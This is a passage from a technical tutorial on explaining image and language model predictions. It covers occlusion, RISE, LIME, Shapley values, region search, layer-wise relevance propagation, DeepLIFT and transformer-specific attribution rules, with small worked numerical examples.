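In their occlusion test, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and "tennis ball" became the most probable label.

The network runs once for each position of the square, plus once for the unaltered image. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64 by 64 pixel square and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 positions and 442 runs.

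In the small network from the first section, occlusion gives (0, 0) because the output falls only when both inputs are missing. The same problem arises in a photograph where either of a dog's ears is enough to identify the breed. A square large enough to cover both ears would reveal their joint effect but produce a coarser map.

### Random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides many parts of the image at once. It draws a grid of 7 by 7 zeros and ones with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random number of pixels. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens the cells with zeros. After N such masks, the score of a pixel is

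RISEᵢ = (1/(p·N)) · Σ f(x ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(i),

where Mₖ(i) is the value of mask k at pixel i, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and p is the probability of a one, here 0.5. The formula estimates the average output over the masks that keep the pixel.

An irrelevant pixel therefore doesn't score zero. In the small network, the four possible masks give outputs of 0, 4, 4 and 4. Both masks that keep x1 give 4, so x1 scores 4, and so does x2. Subtracting the average over all masks, which is 3, leaves 1 for each. With independent on/off masks, the result of this subtraction equals (1 − p) times the difference between the average output with the feature and the average output without it. RISE ranks pixels by the average effect of removing them from images that are already about half hidden.

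Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. These are a tiny fraction of the 2⁴⁹ (about 563 trillion) patterns possible on a 7 by 7 grid, and some of the maps are noisy. Masking each pixel separately would make the sampling problem far worse, and small changes to individual pixels can also affect the output erratically.

In one example from the RISE paper, ResNet50 detected both sheep and a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Because RISE treats every network the same way, it can serve as a control for methods that use a network's internals. If such a method does no better than RISE, internal access has not made its explanations more faithful. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as this kind of control, with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid.

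### A simple model fitted near the image

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one image. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make copies with random sets of superpixels greyed out, and run the network on each.
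3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²).
4. Select a limited number K of superpixels, and fit a weighted linear model with one coefficient for each. The coefficients are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in their timing example and reported that LIME took about ten minutes per image for the Inception network on 2016 hardware. Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 copies.

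The coefficients depend strongly on the width σ. For the small network, suppose the unaltered input has weight 1, each input with one feature removed has 0.5 and the empty input has 0.1. The best linear fit then gives both features a coefficient of 0.8. With equal weights, both coefficients are 2, and as the weight of the empty input approaches zero, they fall to 0, as in occlusion. With a narrow neighbourhood, the coefficients barely reflect the joint effect of the two features because the fit gives little weight to the input where both are missing.

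The samples are also random, so a second run can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that superpixels can't explain a network that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone isn't confined to any one patch. They also note that if the network is strongly nonlinear even near the image, no linear model will fit it well. One can measure the misfit on the sampled copies and report it with the scores.

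### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the target when only the features in a set S are present. With d features in total, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula is easier to understand as an average over orders. Start with nothing, add the features one at a time, and note how much the target changes when feature i arrives. The factor in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

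In the small network, x1 adds 4 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, and each order has a weight of one half, so

φ₁ = ½ · (4 − 0) + ½ · (4 − 4) = 2,

and x2 also scores 2.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which applies these values to the features of a prediction. They considered explanations that assign one number to each present feature and add the numbers up. Only the Shapley values satisfy three requirements:

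- The scores satisfy completeness.
- A feature that is missing from the input scores zero.
- If the network changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, whichever other features are present, its score doesn't fall.

Integrated gradients gave (2.4, 1.6) for the same input. Those scores are also complete, but they depend on the network's behaviour at partial values of the inputs, such as (1.5, 1). The Shapley values use only the four cases in which each input is either fully present or fully absent, and x1 and x2 are interchangeable in those cases.

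### Grouping and sampling

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating the target for every subset of features, and d features have 2ᵈ subsets. If each pixel is a feature, a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 features, and the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits.

Grouping pixels into patches reduces the number of runs needed. Ten patches need only 1,024 runs, but 49 patches still need 563 trillion, which would take nearly 18,000 years at a thousand runs a second. Grouping also changes what the scores mean, because the Shapley value of a patch does not necessarily equal the sum of its pixels' individual values.

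With more than a few patches, the scores have to be estimated by sampling. A simple method is to draw random orders, add the patches one at a time in each order, and record how much each addition changes the output. With 49 patches, 100 orders take about 4,800 runs and give 100 measured differences for each patch. The differences within one order always add up to the total change, so even a small sample satisfies completeness. As with integrated gradients, completeness therefore doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate.

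Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, instead fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that recover the Shapley values when the fit includes every subset:

weight(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The full and empty images have infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up correctly. Nearly full and nearly empty images come next. With 49 patches, the 49 images that show a single patch together have 12.5 times the weight of the 63 trillion images that show 24. LIME, by contrast, gives little weight to nearly empty images. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs than sampling differences for each feature separately to reach similar accuracy.

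### Redundant features

Deng and colleagues write occlusion, Shapley values and RISE as weighted sums of the same differences, v(S with i) − v(S). Occlusion puts all the weight on the case where every other feature is present, while Shapley values spread it over every subset of the other features. This is why the two methods treat redundancy differently. The table compares the small network with two others that also output 0 with no inputs and 4 with both.

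| How the inputs combine | Output with one input | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (the small network) | 4 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Each adds 2 independently | 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Both are necessary | 0 | (4, 4) | (2, 2) |

Occlusion misses redundant features and counts complementary ones twice. Shapley values always add up to the total change in output, but they are identical for all three networks, so removing a feature with a Shapley value of 2 lowers the output by 2 only in the middle row. Both are worth computing. If the occlusion scores add up to much less than the total change, the features are largely redundant, and if they add up to much more, the features mostly work together.

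Redundancy also dilutes Shapley values. If any one of ten patches could raise the output to 4 on its own, each would score 0.4, and a weaker but unique cue worth 0.5 would rank above all of them. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) argues that averaging over many contexts can also obscure effects that appear only when particular regions occur together.

### What to put in place of a missing feature

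None of these formulas specifies what "absent" means. The three options from the first section amount to different definitions of v(S), which Sarpong and Commey write as follows:

- **A fixed value:** v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest), where x′ is the baseline.
- **Independent draws:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where X_rest comes from other inputs.
- **Conditional draws:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where X must share the present features.

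Shapley values depend on what replaces the removed inputs, even when the network uses only one input. Let y = x1, and suppose that the data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (3, 2), equally often. For the input (3, 2), a baseline of zero gives Shapley values of (3, 0), and independent draws give (1.5, 0). Conditional draws give (0.75, 0.75). The network never uses x2, but x2 gets half the credit because x1 is always 3 when x2 is 2.

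Covert and colleagues nevertheless favour conditional draws. They argue that only this choice is consistent with the axioms of probability, and that the scores then measure the information each feature carries. Conditional draws work well for measuring what a feature reveals about the output, but a fixed value or independent draws show more directly which inputs the network uses.

The choice of replacement values also affects how much computation is needed. A fixed value takes one run per subset, while independent draws from 100 background images take 100 runs. Conditional draws need a model of which images are likely. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional draws but give two approximations that need less computation: independent draws, or the average value of each missing feature. Using the average assumes that the features are independent and the network is linear. Neither assumption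 holds for deep networks applied to photographs.

Software can set the replacement colour without the user noticing. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that masking an image after preprocessing uses a constant baseline, the colour that preprocessing turns into zero. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images, the "black" parts of the mask are that average colour.

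### Masked images unlike the training data

In the example with y = x1, drawing the inputs independently also gives the network (3, 0) and (0, 2), which never occur in the data. A photograph with half its patches missing is also unlike the training images. Training fits the network to ordinary inputs and hardly constrains its outputs on such unusual ones.

When pixels are hidden, the class probability can fall either because those pixels were evidence for the class or because the alteration itself disrupted the network's prediction. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* raises this problem for medical images. Masking can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon to the classifier. A region's score then partly reflects the shape of the mask.

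The risk grows with the amount hidden. The 64-by-64-pixel square covers about 8 percent of the image, whereas RISE hides half on average and Kernel SHAP relies heavily on nearly empty images. Networks also differ in how much hiding they tolerate. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) trained several networks on images with randomly hidden patches. AlexNet, an older network, did best with about 10 percent of each image hidden, and ResNet50 with 40 to 50 percent. Without such training, they would probably tolerate less. A difference between two networks' heatmaps may therefore come from how they handle masks rather than which parts of the photograph they use.

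*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reviews the remedies. Filling the gap with generated content looks more natural, but it is complex and can introduce new artefacts. Training the network on masked images makes them familiar to it, but this takes a lot of computation and requires access to the model. Retraining also produces a different network from the one that made the original prediction, which is also a problem for tests that retrain after removal. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring doesn't fully remove the evidence.

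Repeating the measurement with two or three different fills is an easy precaution. If a region scores high with grey, blur and patches from other photographs, its score is unlikely to come from one kind of artefact. Agreement doesn't rule out an effect that all the fills share, and it does little to protect against someone who builds a model to deceive LIME or SHAP by behaving differently on masked inputs.

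### Searching for a small set of regions

One can also search for a few regions that are enough to produce the output, instead of scoring regions by averages. LIMA (Chen and colleagues) starts with an empty image and repeatedly adds the region that most improves an objective. The objective mainly rewards sets of regions that preserve the response when shown alone (sufficiency) and reduce it when removed (necessity). Smaller terms favour confident predictions and varied regions.

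The necessity term helps when inputs are redundant. In the small network, x1 alone gives the full output of 4, so a search for sufficiency alone would stop there and give x2 no credit, even though x2 alone gives the same output. The output falls only when both are removed, so the necessity term also gives credit for adding x2.

Ranking 49 regions with an ordinary greedy search takes 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 evaluations of the objective, and each evaluation can require two runs of the network. LIMA searches from both ends of the ranking at once and takes 805 evaluations. For both methods, the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of regions.

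*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces it further by working in phases. Each phase evaluates every remaining region once and adds the best. It then compares the other regions' gains with that region's gain, keeps those with comparable gains for closer inspection, discards the very weak ones and leaves the rest for later. The phase then re-evaluates only the leading candidates and ends when their gains become small.

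Gu and colleagues prove that the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of regions if two conditions hold. First, the regions must fall into a limited number of groups, such as the patches of one wheel, with most of the gain coming from the first region chosen in each group. Second, adding a region must never lower the objective. Real images can break the second condition. Chen and colleagues compared 1,000 correctly classified images with 1,000 misclassified ones and found that adding a region caused a large drop in the response more often in the misclassified group.

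Gu and colleagues also correct an earlier justification for greedy search. Greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63 percent of the best possible value if adding a region never lowers the objective and each region adds less as the set grows, a property called submodularity. They show that an objective combining sufficiency and necessity can be submodular only if the regions don't interact. The case for greedy search therefore rests on other assumptions and on experiments.

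The tests used 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each of three classifiers, with each photograph divided into about 50 regions. The table shows the results for ResNet-101, a convolutional network. HSIC, a method related to RISE, measures the statistical dependence between the masks and the output.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Runs per image |
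|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.506 | 0.335 | not given |
| RISE | 0.608 | 0.243 | 5,000 |
| HSIC | 0.613 | 0.223 | 1,536 |
| Greedy search | 0.793 | 0.145 | 1,744 |
| PhaseWin | 0.767 | 0.156 | 908 |

Averaged over the three classifiers, PhaseWin kept 95 percent of greedy search's insertion score with 52 percent of the runs. About 13 percent of the images had unstable rankings, in which a region's early gain poorly predicted its later contribution. Excluding those images, PhaseWin came within 2 percent of greedy search. For the object detector Grounding DINO, with 100 regions, PhaseWin cut the runs from 10,100 to about 2,850, but for the vision-language model Florence-2, with 50 regions, it cut them by only 14 percent.

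The search methods outperform RISE partly because they optimise almost the same quantities that the insertion and deletion tests measure. Both the search and the tests also use masked images. A search through hundreds of these images selects the combinations with the highest response, including any whose response is high only because of a masking artefact.

This makes the results on misclassified photographs hard to interpret. For 2,000 images that ResNet-101 got wrong, greedy search found sets of regions that gave the true class an average probability of 0.66. PhaseWin reached 0.61, and adding regions in the order given by RISE reached only 0.33. In many of these photographs, the network may have recognised the right object once the search had hidden a distraction, which would help find the cause of the error. But some sets may work only against one background colour, so they need testing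 with another fill before anyone relies on them.

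## Passing the output's score backward through the layers

Removing regions one at a time takes hundreds or thousands of runs per image, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs one forward run and one backward pass. LRP starts with the target, such as a logit, and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer. Each unit's share is called its relevance. The unit then divides its relevance among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels.

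Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide relevance in proportion to contributions. Suppose that unit j computes the sum zⱼ = Σ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i and bⱼ is the bias, and then applies a ReLU. Input i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to the sum. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ,

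where the sum runs over all the units j that receive input i. The ReLU has a single input, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

The contributions to zⱼ, including the bias, add up to zⱼ, so the fractions add up to 1. The relevances in every layer therefore add up to the target, if the relevance absorbed by the biases is counted. This property, called conservation, resembles completeness, except that the relevances add up to the output itself instead of its difference from a baseline.

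In the small network, the output at (3, 2) is y = 2·5 − 2·3 = 4, so h1 has a relevance of 10 and h2 has −6. Since h1 = 3 + 2, it passes 6 to x1 and 4 to x2. Since h2 = 3 + 2 − 2, its relevance of −6 splits into −6 for x1, −4 for x2 and +4 for the bias. Both inputs end up with 0, and the bias gets the entire output of 4.

Shrikumar and colleagues point out that LRP is equivalent to gradient times input, apart from a scaling factor and the adjustments for numerical stability. In a ReLU network, suppose that the relevance of an active unit is its activation times its gradient, hⱼ · ∂y/∂hⱼ. Since hⱼ = zⱼ, dividing by zⱼ cancels the activation and leaves Rᵢ = xᵢ · Σ wᵢⱼ · ∂y/∂hⱼ, which is xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ. The same step works in every layer, so LRP differs from gradient times input only under a different rule.

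### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

The basic rule is unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit has contributions of 5 and −4.99 and a relevance of 1, its inputs get 500 and −499. The epsilon rule makes the denominator larger:

Rᵢ = Σ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

With ε = 0.1, the inputs get about 45 and −45. The added term absorbs some relevance, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

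The gamma rule favours positive contributions. It replaces each weight w in the basic rule with w + γ · max(w, 0) and treats the biases the same way. The alpha-beta rule handles the two signs separately:

Rᵢ = Σ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1.

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ and zᵢⱼ⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are their totals, including the bias. Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺ rule, which counts only positive contributions.

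Researchers often use different rules in different layers. For microscope images of tissue, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) uses the epsilon rule in the linear layers of language models. It uses the gamma rule in vision transformers because their gradients are much noisier.

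The rules give very different results even in the small network:

| Rule | h1, h2 | x1, x2 | Sum of input scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10, −6 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Basic, bias's part shared in proportion to contributions | 10, −6 | 2.4, 1.6 | 4 |
| Basic, bias's part shared equally | 10, −6 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 8, −4.8 | 0.4, 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 5.71, −1.71 | 2.14, 1.43 | 3.57 |
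| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 4, 0 | 2.4, 1.6 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 8, −4 | 4.8, 3.2 | 8 |

The last row breaks conservation even though α − β = 1. All the contributions to h1 are positive, so the rule doubles them and subtracts nothing, and h1 passes back 16 after receiving 8. The condition guarantees conservation only for units with contributions of both signs.

The z⁺ rule gives sensible input scores but assigns h2 a relevance of 0, even though switching off h2 would raise y from 4 to 10. The basic rule correctly gives h2 a relevance of −6 but assigns no relevance to the inputs. A reasonable heatmap therefore doesn't guarantee reasonable scores for the internal units.

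### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

DeepLIFT avoids the question of what to do with the bias by comparing two runs, one on the input and one on a baseline. Let Δ stand for the change in any value between the two runs. In a linear step, input i contributes wᵢⱼ · Δxᵢ to the change Δzⱼ, and the bias cancels because it is the same in both runs. For the ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the slope with the ratio of the changes:

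multiplier = Δh / Δz.

Multipliers combine like derivatives in backpropagation, where one multiplies them along each path and adds the products. A feature's score is its total multiplier times Δxᵢ, and the scores satisfy completeness. If Δz is close to zero, Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

With the baseline (0, 0), the sum inside h1 rises from 0 to 5 and so does h1, so its multiplier is 1. The sum inside h2 rises from −2 to 3, but h2 itself rises only from 0 to 3, so its multiplier is 3/5. The total multiplier for each input is 2 · 1 − 2 · 0.6 = 0.8, which gives scores of 2.4 and 1.6.

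Integrated gradients gave the same scores. The two methods always agree in a network with one layer of ReLUs and a linear output. Each sum changes at a constant rate along the straight line, so the average slope of its ReLU is Δh/Δz. The methods can differ in deeper networks. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs dozens or hundreds of gradients. But DeepLIFT depends on the baseline in the same way. With a baseline of (1, 1), both multipliers are 1 and both scores are 0.

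The Rescale rule also removes a sudden jump in the scores that gradient times input produces. A single ReLU with a weight of 1 and a bias of −10 outputs 0 for an input of 9.9 and 0.1 for an input of 10.1. Between these two inputs, the input's gradient-times-input score jumps from 0 to 10.1, with −10 assigned to the bias at the higher value. With a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule assigns the input of 10.1 a score of 0.1.

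The Rescale rule handles the minimum of two inputs poorly. A network can compute this minimum as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (3, 2) the minimum is 2, and the rule gives all of it to x2, as does integrated gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative changes entering a ReLU separately and averages over the order in which they are added. RevealCancel gives each input a score of 1, which is its Shapley value.

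### Are the rules more than a matter of taste?

The main objection to LRP is that nothing in the network determines which rule to use. Researchers can try several and keep the one whose heatmaps look best, but a map that outlines a dog looks good whether or not the network relied on the dog. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, concede that the original choice of rules was "mainly heuristic". They also point out that conservation, like completeness, does not determine which rule to use, since even assigning the whole output to the first pixel satisfies it.

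Their reply is to derive the rules from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slopes at a chosen point. They choose a root, a point x̃ where the function is zero, so that the whole output is left to divide:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f(x̃)/∂xᵢ.

A good root for a photograph of a building would be the same photograph without the building. Finding such a root for an entire network is slow and may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands each unit separately. A unit's function is just a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so its roots are easy to find.

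The rule then depends on which inputs are possible:

- If the inputs can take any value, the nearest root leads to the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.
- If the inputs can't be negative, as after a ReLU, one can look for a root by shrinking the inputs that have positive weights. This gives the z⁺ rule.
- If the inputs are pixels with a lowest and a highest value, a similar search within those limits gives the zᴮ rule, which suits the first layer.

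Montavon and colleagues tested the rules on a small network trained to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Squared gradients put much of the relevance on the empty border of the image. Expanding the whole network around a nearby root lost a large part of the output, while the w² and zᴮ rules conserved it. The zᴮ maps also lined up well with the digit, though they were blurred.

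This reply justifies a few settings under stated assumptions, but it replaces the choice of rule with a choice of root point. For y = 2·h1 − 2·h2, the z⁺ rule amounts to lowering h1 from 5 to 3 while keeping h2 at 3, so h1 gets all the credit. The proofs also require biases of zero or less and cover only networks with one layer of ReLUs. For deeper networks, Montavon and colleagues have to approximate how each unit's relevance depends on the layer below.

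### What attention and layer normalization break

Language models and many recent image classifiers are transformers, which represent each word or image patch as a token with its own list of numbers. In an attention step, each token takes a weighted average of "values" from other tokens. The network computes the weights from the tokens too, by multiplying "queries" by "keys" and applying a softmax. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides them by their standard deviation. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies attention and layer normalization as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable.

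Gradient times input fails at normalization layers because their output doesn't depend on the scale of their input. Doubling all the inputs also doubles their standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Gradient times input therefore adds up to almost zero, and nearly all the relevance goes to a bias term. Ali and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant, so the division becomes ordinary scaling and relevance passes through unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues keep this rule and derive it from Deep Taylor decomposition.

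Multiplying an attention weight a by a value v causes a different problem, because both depend on the input. Gradient times input assigns a · v to each factor, so the total is twice the product. AttnLRP gives each factor half of the relevance.

The softmax has an output even without a signal: if all N scores are zero, every weight is 1/N. AttnLRP treats this part as a hidden bias that absorbs relevance:

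Rᵢ = xᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ · Σ R′ⱼ),

where xᵢ is a score entering the softmax, sᵢ is the weight that comes out, and R′ is the relevance arriving at the weights. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, produce weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight, its score gets 2 · (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the bias absorbs 0.76. AttnLRP therefore gives up strict conservation in the softmax. Most earlier attempts to enforce it there could cause severe numerical instability.

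Ali and colleagues' conservative propagation (CP-LRP) avoids the problem by holding the attention weights fixed and sending all the relevance through the values. It explains the output for a given attention pattern, but not why the model attended where it did. A question word that only steers attention towards the answer gets no relevance for doing so. AttnLRP can assign it relevance through the queries and keys.

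Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by replacing parts of the input in two orders, highest-scoring first and lowest-scoring first. The numbers are the areas between the two resulting curves, and higher is better.

| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
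| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

In the vision transformer, switching CP-LRP from the epsilon to the gamma rule raised its result by 3.53, and moving from that version to AttnLRP added only 0.13, so the rule for the ordinary linear layers mattered far more than the treatment of attention. In the language models, both methods used the epsilon rule, so the gains came from how AttnLRP handles the nonlinear parts. The gain was largest in Mixtral, which has extra softmax steps for choosing between subnetworks. On questions that Mixtral answered correctly, AttnLRP's top-scoring token was part of the answer 96 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for CP-LRP.

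"LRP" refers to different procedures for transformers, so comparisons with it need some care. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early code applied the rules only inside attention and skipped the multilayer perceptrons between attention steps. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing rules for transformers also ignore the encoding of each token's position, which violates conservation. Writing rules for each new architecture is laborious, so *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead runs LRP on the graph of elementary operations that software already records for computing gradients.

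Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used AttnLRP on models that answer questions about images and sound. Wrong answers tended to come with low relevance on the image or audio tokens. Allouche and Keshet then adjusted the keys and values at each step to shift relevance towards those tokens. With this adjustment, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs rose from 79.8 to 87.9 percent. The total relevance of the image therefore seems related to how much the model uses it, though the result doesn't test the scores of individual tokens.

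### Layer-wise target propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) passes a direction backward instead of a quantity. A language model computes a word's logit as the dot product of its final internal state and a list of weights for that word. LTP starts with these weights and works out, layer by layer, which direction in the earlier states would raise the logit. The score of a token or component is the dot product of its output and the direction at that point in the network.

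At each step, LTP divides the influence between paths that carry content (the values) and paths that control where that content goes (queries, keys and similar gates). By default, each kind gets half, as in AttnLRP's rule for products. LTP also uses AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax.

The tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either blanked the highest-scoring tokens or kept only those, then measured the probability of the correct next word. LTP had the best combined score on all three datasets: 28.1 on factual sentences (the next-best method scored 19.6), 74.8 on reading comprehension (next best 72.4) and 30.2 on film reviews (next best 11.9). The comparison did not include AttnLRP, the most similar method, so it is unclear how much of the lead is due to LTP itself.

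For internal components, Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with activation patching, which overwrites one component's activation at a time and reruns the network. Across 1,024 attention heads, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 heads appeared in both top-20 lists. The rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. On long reading passages, LTP took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371.

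Input scores were most faithful when content received 50 to 70 percent of the weight and control received the rest. Component scores were most faithful with about 20 percent on content. The even split is a compromise between the two, so the choice of rule still depends partly on tuning.

### Backward attribution as a game

Deep Taylor decomposition did not derive the general alpha-beta rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives it by describing the backward pass as a game between two players. Play starts at the output and moves from each unit to one of its inputs, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. An input's score is the weighted share of routes that reach it on one player's turn, minus the share that reach it on the other's. In one version of the game, the scores equal the gradient. In another, the players choose moves at random, with larger contributions more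 likely to be chosen, and the scores exactly equal the alpha-beta relevances as long as the network uses ReLUs.

In the second version, a temperature τ controls how strongly the players favour the largest contribution. At τ = 1, the inputs of h1 in the small network share its relevance in the ratio 3 to 2, as in LRP. Setting τ = 0.5 squares the contributions, so the ratio becomes 9 to 4. Lower temperatures therefore give sharper maps.

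The paper tested these settings on ViT-B/16, holding the attention weights fixed. It searched 2,021 configurations of all the methods on 50 images and evaluated the selected ones on 565 others. One measure is how well the scores fall on the object, as marked by hand-drawn masks. The other is how the class score changes as the top-ranked 20 percent of pixels are removed.

| Method | Scores on the object (higher is better) | Class score during removal (lower is better) |
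|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Game, tuned to fit the object | 0.711 | 7.48 |

The tuned game beat every other method at fitting the object, but did worse than the plain alpha-beta rule at finding the pixels that the class score depended on. Tuning it for the removal test instead improved that result to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP and the gamma rule. The paper acknowledges that the architecture doesn't determine a single game, so its theorem shows what the alpha-beta rule computes but not that it is the right rule. The measurements also partly support the objection about attractive maps, because on this network, choosing the settings whose maps best matched the object would have produced less faithful scores.

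## Scoring the filters behind a single prediction

An internal unit's LRP relevance depends on the propagation rule, and the z⁺ rule gave h2 in the small network a relevance of 0. Other measures score internal units without a propagation rule. They differ in whether they consider how active the unit is, how steeply the target depends on it, and how the unit responds to the input.

### From activation to conductance

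The simplest score is the unit's activation h, which a single forward run provides for every unit. In the small network, the activations are 5 for h1 and 3 for h2, which suggests that both units support the output. An activation can't be negative after a ReLU, so it can't show that h2 lowers y. *Shannon observables* (2025) tested activation statistics on small digit classifiers with three hidden layers of five neurons each. Neither these statistics nor the size of a neuron's weights consistently predicted how much accuracy dropped when that neuron was missing. The activation statistics were unlikely to predict the drop in this test because most neurons were saturated on almost every image.

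Ablation measures how removing a unit changes the output, here by setting the unit to zero and rerunning the rest of the network. Without h1, y is −6, so h1 scores 4 − (−6) = 10. Without h2, y is 10, so h2 scores 4 − 10 = −6. The drawback is that every unit needs its own run.

Gradient times activation, h · ∂f/∂h, estimates the result of ablation from one forward and one backward pass. It assumes that the slope stays constant as the activation goes from its current value to zero. Here the slopes are 2 and −2, so the scores are 5 · 2 = 10 and 3 · (−2) = −6. The assumption holds exactly in this example because y is linear in h1 and h2.

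Gradient times activation fails when a unit's effect saturates. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives the example of a network that computes h = 2x and then z = min(h, 1). (The paper prints "max", but its numbers are only correct with "min".) At x = 1, h is 2 and z is 1. The slope of z with respect to h is zero there, so gradient times activation is 0, even though setting h to zero would lower z from 1 to 0.

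The opposite error occurs just above a threshold. Suppose the output is max(h − 1, 0) and h is 1.1. The output is only 0.1, but the slope is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1. In their version of this example, Dhamdhere and colleagues place the input just below 1, where the slope is zero, but their point is correct just above 1.

Two further measures collect slopes along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, as integrated gradients does. Internal influence is the average slope:

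internal influence = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂h dα.

This is the measure of Leino and colleagues with the points on the line as the population of inputs.

Conductance also includes how strongly the unit responds to the input:

conductance = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα,

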